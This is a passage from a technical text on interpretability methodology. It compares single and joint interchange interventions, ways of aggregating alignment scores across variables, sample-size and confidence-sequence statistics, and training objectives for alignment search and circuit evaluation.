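A small network can have this problem. Suppose the task is to compute y = V₁ AND V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are independent fair bits. The network stores each bit at its own site, and the alignment maps each variable to the correct site. The network also stores a copy of both bits elsewhere. If both sites differ from their copies, the network computes y from the copies. Otherwise, it computes y from the sites.

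A single-variable intervention can make only one site disagree with the copy, so the network always uses the new value, and both variables score 100%. In a joint intervention, both new values differ from the old ones with probability 1/4. When they do, the network reverts to the original bits, while the high-level model uses their opposites. The outputs then differ if the original bits were both 0 or both 1, which happens half the time. The joint intervention fails with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so it scores 87.5%.

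Single-variable tests would not reveal this fault, however many were run, because every score would be 100% and the high-level model would pass any threshold. The average and the minimum detect the fault only if they include the joint swap, which lowers them to 95.8% and 87.5%. *PLOT* and the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues both score one variable at a time, so neither would detect the fault.

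### When single interventions determine joint effects

Researchers in other fields have the same difficulty. A company that advertises through several channels may want to know how they work together, but it can't afford to test every combination. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, ask whether experiments on one variable at a time can reveal the effect of changing several. They show that in general they can't, using two models with binary variables that differ only in the equation for the outcome Y:

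$$Y = A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge C \wedge U \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y = A_2 \wedge C \wedge U.$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". In both models, $A_1 = C$ and $A_2 = A_1 \wedge C \wedge V$, where C, U and V are independent bits that each equal 1 with probability $p$. The experimenter sees only $A_1$, $A_2$ and Y. The models disagree about whether $A_1$ affects Y directly, but most experiments don't show the disagreement:

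- If nobody intervenes, or somebody sets only $A_1$, then $A_2$ can be 1 only when $A_1$ is 1. The extra $A_1$ in the first equation makes no difference.
- If somebody sets only $A_2$, then $A_1$ still equals C. Both equations already require C to be 1, so the extra $A_1$ again makes no difference.
- If somebody sets $A_1$ to 0 and $A_2$ to 1, the first model always gives Y = 0. The second gives Y = 1 whenever C and U are both 1, which has probability $p^2$.

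In the first two cases the models agree for every setting of C, U and V, so comparing outputs one input at a time, as IIA does, wouldn't distinguish them either. A joint interchange intervention with a single source would also miss the difference, because no input gives both $A_1 = 0$ and $A_2 = 1$. The researcher needs a separate source for each variable. Suppose the second model is the network, the first is the high-level model, and the bits are fair. A two-source swap then fails when the first source has $A_1 = 0$ (probability 1/2), the second has $A_2 = 1$ (1/4), and the base has C = U = 1 (1/4). This happens in one swap in 32, so two-source swaps score 96.9%, while every other type of swap scores 100%.

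Single interventions are enough if the variables contribute to the outcome separately and their contributions add up. Kekić and colleagues assume that

$$Y = \sum_{k} f_k(A_k, C_k) + U,$$

where each $f_k$ can be any function and each $C_k$ is a hidden factor that directly affects only $A_k$ and Y. They also assume that the variables cover the same range of values in every experiment. Under these assumptions, they prove that ordinary observations and one experiment per variable determine the joint effect, given unlimited data.

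Much of the difficulty in the proof comes from the hidden factors. A researcher who can see every activation in a network can add the effects of separate swaps, provided those effects are additive. If swapping V₁ raises an output by 2 and swapping V₂ raises it by 3, swapping both raises it by 5. The small conjunction network from the first section is additive until its last step, where it compares $h_1 + h_2$ with 1.8. Someone who recorded this sum for each swap of one variable, and not just the final "true" or "false", could calculate the result of every joint swap. The network with the spare copy is not additive, because the effect of swapping one site depends on whether the other site disagrees with the copy.

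This works only if the network itself is additive. Even if the high-level model adds its variables, the network may combine them in some other way. Kekić and colleagues warn against assuming additivity without evidence. They mention ecological research in which several threats together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, so additive models underestimated the risk of extinction.

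Inferring joint effects can also take a lot of data. In simulations with five variables, Kekić and colleagues needed more than ten times as much data to match the accuracy of a model trained directly on joint interventions. Collecting the extra data may be worthwhile for a company or a hospital, where joint experiments can be very expensive. For a neural network, a joint swap needs at most one extra run for each additional source, so doing the swap is usually easier than inferring its result.

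### A fault that joint swaps miss

Now suppose a different network computes V₁ and V₂ with no spare copy, but the researcher aligns V₁ with the site that holds V₂, and V₂ with the site that holds V₁.

When the researcher swaps V₁ alone, the high-level model predicts V₁′ ∧ V₂, where the prime marks a value from the source. The network computes V₁ ∧ V₂′. These two conjunctions share no bits, and each is true with probability 1/4, so they differ with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The score is therefore 62.5%, which is below the do-nothing baseline of 75% and gives a corrected score of −0.5.

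If the researcher swaps both sites using one source, the score is 100% and doesn't reveal the mistake, because both of the source's bits reach the network at the sites where it stores them. Using two sources reveals the mistake again. The high-level model combines V₁ from the first source with V₂ from the second, while the network combines V₂ from the first with V₁ from the second, so the score is 62.5%.

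| Swap | Network with a spare copy | Network with mixed-up sites | Do-nothing baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ alone | 100% | 62.5% | 75% |
| V₂ alone | 100% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Both, from one source | 87.5% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Both, from two sources | 87.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The network with the spare copy passes the single-swap test, and the alignment with the mixed-up sites passes the joint-swap test when all the swapped values come from one source. Neither test can replace the other, and a paper that reports a joint score has to state how many sources it used.

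The one-source swap misses the mix-up because it tests the two sites as a single block. Since IIA compares only outputs, any other way of dividing the same activations between V₁ and V₂ would get the same score under this swap, even one that assigned them all to a single variable.

In one example from the price task that Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca, the base has a price of $1.50 and a range of $2.50 to $7.50, and the source has a price of $9.50 and a range of $3.50 to $8.50. The right answer to both is "no", because the base price is below its lower limit and the source price is above its upper limit. If we swap only the variable for whether the price is above the lower limit, the high-level model treats both limits as satisfied and predicts "yes", which is not the answer to either input. If we swap both variables, it predicts "no", the same answer as for the source, so any site that carries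 the source's whole answer would pass this second test.

Joint swaps with separate sources are a stricter test than single swaps. If they succeed for every combination of a base and sources, every single swap succeeds too. A single swap is a joint swap that uses the base as the source for all the other variables, which leaves the activations at their sites unchanged.

This holds only for a perfect score on every combination. Suppose each of two variables has ten equally likely values, and the network fails whenever exactly one of them changes. Swapping one variable alone would then fail every time its value changes. But randomly swapping both variables, each from its own source, changes exactly one value only 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the joint score could be as high as 82%.

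### Which swaps the experiments used

Geiger and colleagues used both types of swap in their work on distributed alignment search. Their formula for IIA swaps every variable at once. But according to an appendix, when the high-level model had two variables, they randomly chose either to swap both, each from its own source, or to swap only one.

To swap both variables together, they first multiply the activations by a rotation matrix $R$, which puts each variable's site in a separate block of coordinates. They then build a new vector, taking V₁'s block from the first source, V₂'s block from the second, and all other coordinates from the base. Finally, they undo the rotation and run the rest of the network. Because the blocks don't overlap, writing in one variable does not overwrite the other.

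They tested this on two tasks. The first was hierarchical equality, with one variable for each pair of shapes. In the second, BERT, a language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The two variables for this task are whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second. For each task, they also tested a causal model with only one of the two variables, which allows only single swaps. The table gives the best score across several sizes of site.

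| Task and layer | Two variables, single and joint swaps | One variable, single swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, layer 1, 16 neurons | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical equality, layer 1, 32 neurons | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sentence pairs, layer 7 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Sentence pairs, layer 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentence pairs, layer 11 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for two variables rule out both of the faults above, at least on the sampled inputs, because a mixture can reach 1.00 only if nearly all of its single and joint swaps succeed. The lower scores are harder to interpret. At layer 7, joint swaps may fail where single swaps succeed, or BERT may not store the negation variable there in a usable form. Separate scores for each type of swap and each variable would show which explanation is right.

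In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues used one source for each intervention. Their appendix describes each test example as a base, a source, a label for the variable to swap, and the predicted answer. The 0.86 for the model with both price limits therefore appears to come from single swaps, some of one limit and some of the other, although their formula for IIA gives every variable its own source and could suggest a joint score. The result is evidence that Alpaca represents the limits separately, but it doesn't show what happens when both change at once.

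Wu and colleagues also note that aligning two variables is harder than aligning one and slightly lowers the scores at several positions in the text. Their tests swap one variable at a time, so this drop must come from having to find two good sites together, not from an interaction between the swaps.

### Swapping more units at once

Asiaee measured how scores change as joint swaps get larger. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to recognize handwritten digits, then made smaller versions that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the units in the second layer. Each smaller version served as a high-level model of the original. In each test, he ran the original network on one image but gave each retained unit a probability p of taking its value from a second image instead. He then made the matching change in the smaller network and checked whether the two networks named the same digit.

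The table covers two ways of making the smaller network. Affine replacement merges units using learned linear formulas, and variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least.

| Method | Units kept | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine replacement | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |
| Affine replacement | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| Affine replacement | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
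| Variance-based pruning | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |
| Variance-based pruning | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| Variance-based pruning | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |

With 256 units, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the average number of swapped units from about 26 to 128. If each swapped unit independently had the same small chance of causing a failure, the scores would fall only from 0.984 and 0.990 to about 0.92 and 0.95. They fell to 0.559 and 0.689, so the effects of the swaps evidently aren't independent, and good results on small joint swaps are a poor guide to results on large ones.

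The methods' ranking was more stable than their scores. Affine replacement did better than variance-based pruning with 64 units at both values of p, and worse with 256. With 128 units the order reversed between the two values of p, but the difference of 0.01 at p = 0.5 is well within the margin of error.

These results are only indirect evidence about high-level models with named variables. The variables here are individual hidden units, which nobody has tied to a concept, whereas a high-level model usually has a few variables with much larger sites. Even at p = 0.1, almost no test swaps just one of the 256 units, so the experiment compares moderate joint swaps with large ones and doesn't measure single swaps.

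### Activations that no input produces

The drop could also occur because the network is given a mixture of two images. At p = 0.5, about half of the retained units come from one image and half from another, perhaps a 3 and an 8. The network never receives such a mixture in normal use and may have no stable way of classifying it. Two networks could then give different outputs even if they process real images in the same way. When discussing how to limit extreme scores, Asiaee notes that they can reflect interventions outside the usual distribution "rather than meaningful causal effects".

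The main objection to joint swaps is that they can put the network into an impossible state. A high-level model is supposed to explain what the network does, but the test may then measure how the network breaks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined a wide range of intervention methods and found that they often produce activations unlike the network's natural ones. The difference can be harmless, for instance if it has no effect on later layers, or "pernicious" if it changes how they respond. As a remedy, the paper tests a modified training loss, which can make interventions work better outside the usual distribution, though only on synthetic tasks so far.

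However, single swaps can also produce impossible states. In the price example, no price can be both below the lower limit and above the upper one. If the base price is too low and the source price is too high, swapping only the variable for the upper limit produces this combination. Swapping both variables from the same source does not, because both values then come from one real input. The objection therefore applies to mixing values from different inputs, which happens in single swaps and in joint swaps with several sources. Joint swaps with one source avoid some of this mixing, but they also fail to detect when the variables' sites have been mixed up.

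Interchange interventions already limit the problem, because each site receives only values that some input produces. Only the combination can be new. A researcher could also exclude combinations that never occur together, but this can remove a test they need. In the example from Kekić and colleagues, the only intervention that separates the two models sets $A_1$ to 0 and $A_2$ to 1, and no ordinary input produces that combination. The spare copy raises a similar difficulty, because the sites always agree with it on ordinary inputs.

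Whether to exclude these combinations depends on the purpose of the high-level model. Somebody who only wants to predict a network's behavior on ordinary inputs can exclude them, because the rival models make the same predictions on those inputs. But editing two variables at once requires knowing what the network does in the resulting state, even if that state is unnatural. Anyone who claims that the network stores two variables that can be changed independently also needs to know this, because that claim covers the new combinations.

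A useful compromise is to measure how far the activations after each swap are from the nearest natural ones, and to report separate scores for swaps that stay close and swaps that don't. Failures among the close swaps are strong evidence against the high-level model. Failures among the distant swaps could mean either that the model is wrong or that the network was in an unfamiliar state. Successes among the distant swaps also need some caution, since the network may reach the predicted answer through a process it doesn't normally use.

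### Testing fewer sets

Running 1,000 interventions for each of the $2^k - 1$ sets would take about a million interventions for ten variables and about a billion for twenty. Researchers with more than a few variables therefore have to choose which sets to test.

One option is to test every variable alone and every pair, which means 55 sets of variables for a model with ten and 210 for a model with twenty. This would catch the spare copy, but not a three-variable version of it. Suppose a network computes the logical AND of V₁, V₂ and V₃, and reverts to its spare copy only when all three sites disagree with that copy. Every single-variable score and every pair score is 100%. Swapping all three variables scores 96.9%, because it fails when every bit changes (probability 1/8) and the original bits were all 0 or all 1 (probability 1/4).

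Adding the full set, with a separate source for each variable, would catch this fault but require testing one more set. Full-set swaps also cover some smaller changes. If the variables are fair bits, a random source has the same value as the base half the time, so a typical swap of ten variables changes the values of about five. This is not quite the same as swapping five sites and leaving the rest alone, because the other five sites still receive activations from other inputs.

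Kekić and colleagues also show that if the outcome is a sum of contributions from separate groups of variables, it is enough to run joint interventions within each group. Variables in the same group can interact in any way, and can even share hidden causes. If ten variables form five pairs, each pair has three sets to test, for a total of 15 instead of 1,023. The researcher has to justify the grouping, for example by swapping variables from different groups together on a sample of inputs and checking that their effects on the network's raw output add up.

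If a large joint swap fails, the researcher can find the variables responsible by restoring the base's activations at one site after another and repeating the test each time. When restoring any one of the sites still swapped makes the failure disappear, those sites together cause it. For the network with three variables and a spare copy, this procedure would end with all three variables still swapped.

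## How the rule affects estimation and search

Except in small examples, researchers estimate each score from a random sample of interventions, then use the estimates to compare candidate sites and high-level models. The rule for combining scores affects how many interventions they need to sample and which candidates they choose.

### How many tests a score needs

Suppose a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws each one independently. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, says that with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated score is within

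$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. Asiaee uses this to plan experiments. An interval with half-width ε needs at least log(2/δ) / (2ε²) tests. For a half-width of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 tests.

An average over five variables is a single score, so 738 tests are enough in total, split equally among the variables. Five separate intervals that must all be correct at once require more tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error probability by five, so each score needs 1,060 tests, for a total of 5,300. The number of tests per score grows logarithmically with the number of scores. Scoring all 1,023 nonempty subsets of ten variables takes 2,124 tests per subset, or over two million in total.

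Correcting for the do-nothing baseline magnifies the uncertainty. In the running example, A's baseline is 87.5%, so the correction divides by 0.125 and turns an error of 0.05 in the raw score into an error of 0.4. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 64 times as many tests, about 47,000. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic for scores close to 100%, but a corrected score from a few hundred tests can still be very imprecise if most of the tests are idle.

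The strictest worst-case claim is that no individual swap fails. Random sampling can refute this claim by finding one failure, but only a complete check or a mathematical proof can confirm it. If 738 random swaps all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence, or about 2,150 failures among the 531,441 two-source interventions of the hierarchical equality task.

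### Checking the results along the way

The 738 tests give a valid interval only if the researcher waits until the end. Someone who checks the score after every hundred tests and stops when it is high enough has several chances to stop at a score that is high by luck. Asiaee's remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true score, so the researcher can check at any time and stop for any reason.

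The simplest version divides the error probability δ among all possible sample sizes, giving test number n a share of 6δ/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to δ. The intervals are wider as a result. After 738 tests the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,170 tests.

A second version gives much narrower intervals when the results vary little. It treats every possible disagreement rate m as a claim to bet against. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if the network and the high-level model disagree on test t, and 0 if they agree. Starting with a capital of 1, the bettor has

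$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t-m)\big)$$

after n tests, where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any m against which it does.

Asiaee limits the bets to between −½ and ½. If every test succeeds, the largest bet against a disagreement rate of 10% multiplies the capital by 1.05 per test, so the capital first passes 20 after 62 tests. An experiment under this limit therefore needs at least 62 tests to establish a score above 90%.

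He tried both versions on the digit-recognition networks from the previous section, swapping each unit with probability 0.1. The table gives the number of tests needed to show that a smaller network's score was above a target, with a limit of 10,000 tests.

| Smaller network | Estimated score | Target | Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning, 256 units | 0.990 | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
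| Affine replacement, 256 units | 0.984 | 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Affine replacement, 128 units | 0.956 | 0.90 | 3,393 | 131 |
| Random pruning, 256 units | 0.954 | 0.90 | 3,549 | 249 |
| Affine replacement, 64 units | 0.929 | 0.90 | not reached | 1,813 |
| Variance-based pruning, 128 units | 0.917 | 0.90 | not reached | 4,725 |
| Variance-based pruning, 256 units | 0.990 | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
| Affine replacement, 256 units | 0.984 | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |

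The closer a score is to its threshold, the more tests it takes to determine whether the score passes. When each variable has its own threshold, the variable that barely passes will therefore require most of the tests.

A researcher who finds failures may want to run more tests like them. A plain average of the results would then be wrong, because it would reflect the new mixture of tests rather than the declared distribution. Suppose the declared distribution swaps A, B or C alone with equal probability, but the researcher uses half of the tests to swap A and draws the other half from the declared distribution. A is then swapped in two thirds of the tests, and B and C in one sixth each. The plain average falls from 91.7% to 89.6%.

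*Importance weighting* corrects this by multiplying each result by the test's declared probability divided by its actual probability. Failures on A count half, failures on B count double, and the estimate returns to 91.7%. If the researcher chooses a share α of the tests and draws the rest from the declared distribution, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Asiaee's intervals require this limit, and they also require the researcher to choose how to sample each test before seeing its result.

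Targeted sampling did not save tests in his experiments. Random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a score of about 0.55 was below 0.70, while sampling that he kept updating toward past failures took 118. Random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests to show that a score of about 0.92 was above 0.90, and targeted sampling took 3,800. He used only five runs for each, so the first difference may be due to chance. Targeting is still useful for collecting failures to study.

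### Estimating the lowest score

An average of unbiased estimates is unbiased, but the lowest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, below the lowest true score. Suppose five variables all have a true score of 90%, and the researcher runs 100 tests on each. Each estimate then has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the lowest of the five is about 86.5% on average. With twenty such variables, it is about 84.4%, so a high-level model with more variables looks worse even if every variable is equally good.

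More tests shrink the bias. With 1,000 tests per variable, the lowest of the five scores averages 88.9%. The bias also disappears if one variable scores far below the rest, because chance then seldom changes which one is lowest. Retesting the lowest-scoring variable on new interventions gives an unbiased estimate of its own score, although another variable may have the lowest true score.

A lower bound for the minimum is easier to find. The researcher computes a 95% lower bound for each variable and takes the lowest. The result can be too high only if the bound for the truly worst variable is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time, so no correction for the number of variables is needed. With Hoeffding's inequality, a one-sided margin of 0.05 takes 600 tests per variable.

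### Requiring every variable to pass

The same reasoning applies to a threshold on every variable, and it is well known in medicine. Some clinical trials must show that a drug improves each of several outcomes. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* (Schoenen, Heussen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, the *intersection-union test*. The null hypothesis is that the drug fails on at least one outcome. The trial tests each outcome at the ordinary 5% level and succeeds only if every test is significant.

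Accepting a high-level model means rejecting the hypothesis that at least one variable's score is at or below the threshold. If A's score is at or below the threshold, the model can be accepted only if A wrongly passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. Requiring B and C to pass as well can only make acceptance less likely.

A claim that at least one variable passes does need a correction for multiple testing. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false success. Schoenen and colleagues use the Šidák correction, which would lower the level for each of five tests to about 1%. A researcher who searches 100 sites and reports that one works is making the same type of claim, even if a site must pass on every variable to count as working.

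*Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* describes tests of this kind as testing an "AND" hypothesis, and tests of a combined outcome as testing an "AVERAGE" hypothesis. The same distinction applies to whether a causal model must pass on every variable or only on the mean score. A significant average effect in a trial does not show that the drug improves each outcome, however many patients took part.

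The stricter rule makes good candidates fail more often. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives the example of two independent outcomes that each have an 80% chance of passing, so both pass only 64% of the time. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* reports that detecting a medium-sized effect with 80% probability takes 64 people per group for one outcome and 83 if two outcomes must both succeed.

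Suppose five variables each have a true IIA of 90% and the threshold is 85%. By the usual normal approximation, an 80% chance of showing that their average is above the threshold takes about 280 tests in total. For an 80% chance that all five pass, each variable needs a 95.6% chance of passing, which takes about 480 tests per variable, or 2,400 in total. For most networks, running that many tests takes little compute.

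### When the mean and the minimum disagree

Sampling error shrinks with more tests, but the rules can still rank candidates differently when every score is exact. Take two alignments for a model with three variables, with these baseline-corrected scores:

| Alignment | Scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Even | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

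A search that maximizes the mean picks the uneven alignment, and one that maximizes the minimum picks the even one. The even alignment is better if all three variables need to work reasonably well. But the uneven one may be a better starting point for more research, since it has nearly perfect sites for two variables and shows that the problem is with the third.

If the sites don't overlap, the researcher can combine the two alignments by keeping the first two sites of the uneven one and taking the third from the even one. The combined alignment scores 0.98, 0.97 and 0.72, which is better than either original under every rule in the table. Picking the best site for each variable maximizes both the mean and the minimum. The rules conflict only when the variables can't all have their best sites at once, for example because those sites share directions in a layer, or when the candidates are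 different high-level models. Joint swaps may also show that sites that work well separately don't work well together.

Some searches need fewer tests under the minimum. Once a few tests show that one variable in a candidate scores clearly below the best minimum found so far, the researcher can drop the candidate without testing its other variables. Under the mean, high scores on those variables might still offset the low one.

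The winning score is too high on average, whatever the rule. If 100 sites all have a true score of 80% and get 100 tests each, the highest measured score will be about 90%. Asiaee recommends correcting for the number of candidates. The researcher can also choose the winner on one set of interventions and measure its score on another.

He also recommends comparing two candidates on the same interventions, because the difference between their results usually varies less than either score. He did this for affine replacement and random pruning with 256 units at a swap probability of 0.5, and their disagreement rates differed by 0.033. The Hoeffding interval for this difference had a half-width of 0.067 and included zero, while the betting interval had a half-width of 0.016 and excluded it.

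### Choosing a site for each variable

The method in *PLOT* selects sites one variable at a time, after matching all the variables with candidate sites together. It works in four steps:

1. For each variable, record how swapping it changes the high-level model's output over many pairs of inputs. Do the same for each candidate site in the network.
2. Match variables to sites by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one collection to another. Moving weight is cheap if a variable and a site have similar effects on the output.
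3. For each variable, keep the K sites that received the most weight. On a second set of pairs, try several values of K and several strengths of intervention, and choose the combination with the highest IIA for that variable.
4. Measure the chosen intervention's IIA on a third set of pairs.

Every variable starts with the same amount of weight, so a variable with strong effects cannot crowd out the others. Equal weight doesn't guarantee a good match, since a variable's weight must go somewhere even if no site represents that variable. The separate test set in the last step avoids the selection bias described above.

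For large networks, the method first picks a layer for each variable and then searches within that layer. Distributed alignment search can also use the chosen layer, which avoids training at every layer. The table shows IIA and running time for the position and letter variables of the multiple-choice task, averaged over five runs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Position | Letter | Mean | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
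| *PLOT* in two stages, principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| Learned mask over principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15 |
| *PLOT*, then alignment search | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
| Alignment search at every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |

In the first two rows, the two-stage method has the higher mean and the mask has the higher minimum, so the ranking depends on the rule. But the gaps are less than 0.01, while the position scores have standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.11 between runs, so neither ranking is reliable.

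Choosing the best method for each variable would make a larger difference. Alignment search at every layer did best on the position, and the two-stage method did best on the letter. Combining them would give a mean of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.92, well above any single method. In the one run for which the paper lists layers, the two sites were in layers 17 and 24, so they wouldn't overlap. Because this choice of methods is based on the test results, a researcher would still have to confirm the scores on new pairs, and would also have to test the two sites together.

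### Adding and deleting variables

When the candidates are different high-level models, a researcher can improve the combined score without learning anything new about the network. Suppose a model has two variables with corrected scores of 0.98 and 0.30, for a mean of 0.64. Adding two variables with perfect scores raises the mean to 0.82. Such variables are easy to find, because a variable that just repeats part of the input will usually score close to 1 when it is aligned with the place where the network reads that part.

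Splitting a high-scoring variable has a similar effect. If the variable at 0.98 becomes two variables that each score 0.98, the mean rises to 0.75, although the model's claims have not changed. Neither change affects the minimum, which stays at 0.30.

The minimum has the opposite weakness, because deleting the weak variable raises it from 0.30 to 0.98, and also raises the mean. Sometimes deletion is right, since the network may not represent the variable at all. But the smaller model explains less, and a search that rewards only fit will keep deleting variables. Even a model with no intermediate variables gets a perfect score under every rule if the network answers ordinary inputs correctly.

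Zennaro and colleagues give an example of this in their 2023 paper on information loss. They start with a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer and simplify it to two variables, smoking and a health index. The interventional consistency error, the largest distance between the two models' predictions, is about 0.385. If they simplify to a single variable, the model carries no information, but the error is 0 because no effect of one variable on another is left to compare. They therefore define further measures, including one for how much of the detailed result is lost by working through the simpler model.

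Researchers can prevent much of this by fixing the variables before they look at the scores and comparing only alignments of those variables. To compare models with different variables, they need to report both what each model explains and how well it fits, as Pîslar and colleagues do with strength and faithfulness.

### Training on several variables

Some methods train for high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They can't optimize IIA directly, because a small change in a network's weights usually leaves every output, and so the score, unchanged. Instead, they minimize a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives high probability to the output that the high-level model predicts.

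In interchange intervention training, from the 2022 paper on inducing causal structure, Geiger and colleagues change the network itself so that it follows the high-level model. Each variable j has its own loss $L_j$, summed over pairs of base and source, and training reduces the sum

$$L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_k.$$

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every variable's loss is zero. Otherwise, the sum behaves like an average. Losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 add up to 1.2, which is better than three losses of 0.45, which add up to 1.35. Cross-entropy partly offsets this, because a variable that already fits well has little influence on further training. Training then mainly improves the variable that fits poorly, unless improving it harms the others.

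One of their experiments shows that the choice of swaps can matter as much as the weights. Each input was a grid of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The high-level model had a variable for each digit. Training left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test data included them. When the loss covered only swaps between matching positions, IIA was 99.5% on the training data and 16.9% on the test data, so a low total loss over all the variables did not guarantee accuracy on combinations that training had left out. After they added swaps between different positions, IIA was 99.0% on the training data and 94.9% on the test data.

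Distributed alignment search trains the alignment but not the network. Geiger and colleagues give a general loss for it that, like their formula for IIA, covers only swaps of all the variables together, so it has no separate term for each variable. If a swap fails, the loss does not show which site was responsible, and a variable that rarely affects the output contributes little to it. Reweighting the variables requires grouping the interventions by which variables they swap.

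With separate losses, one can move gradually from the average to the worst case by minimizing

$$F_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\beta L_j}\right).$$

At each step, this is the same as training on a weighted sum of the losses, in which variable j has the weight $e^{\beta L_j}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all variables. As β approaches 0, the weights become equal and the objective becomes the mean loss. As β grows, the objective approaches the largest loss. For losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, the variable with the largest loss gets a third of the weight when β is near 0, 55% when β is 1, and 98% when β is 5.

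A large β works badly if the network doesn't represent one of the variables. Alignment search can't reduce that variable's loss, so it would devote nearly all of its training to that variable and neglect the ones it could locate. Noise is also a problem with a large β, because the largest of several losses from a small batch of examples is often largest only by chance. A moderate β, or a separate search for each variable, avoids most of these problems.

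### When the score prefers the worse candidate

All of these methods assume that a higher score means a better candidate. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption for circuits. A circuit's faithfulness score measures how closely the network's outputs match the original ones when all activations outside the circuit are replaced. The paper compares pairs of circuits of the same size, so neither can score higher just by including more of the network.

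For each pair of circuits, they computed faithfulness on 100 prompts, using Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the outputs. They measured behavior on 100 other prompts, for most tasks as how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact network. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on behavior.

The circuits came from four automatic search methods, applied to four tasks in pretrained language models. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the search method. The losses were small, averaging one to two percentage points of behavior, and with 100 test prompts some of these misrankings are probably noise. When the activations were replaced with zeros, faithfulness misranked 38% to 44% of the pairs. For one search method, the average loss in those misranked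 pairs was almost 12 points, which is too large to dismiss.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the replacements, which give the circuit inputs unlike those it normally receives. A circuit can then score higher because it works well on unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both sets. They tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, which made success more likely, but restoring 80% of the eligible groups of connections worked for 92 pairs with only ten attempts each.

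These are scores for whole circuits, so the percentages don't carry over to IIA for named variables. The proposed cause might carry over, because swapping a site also gives later layers a combination of activations that may never occur normally. If so, replacing the mean with the minimum would not help, because the individual scores would already be misleading. Combining different metrics may not help either. In 8.5% of comparisons between the circuits from these searches, Kullback–Leibler divergence and two other faithfulness metrics all ranked the worse circuit as better. A more useful check is whether one alignment still scores higher than another when the researcher samples the sources differently or keeps only the swaps that stay close to natural activations.
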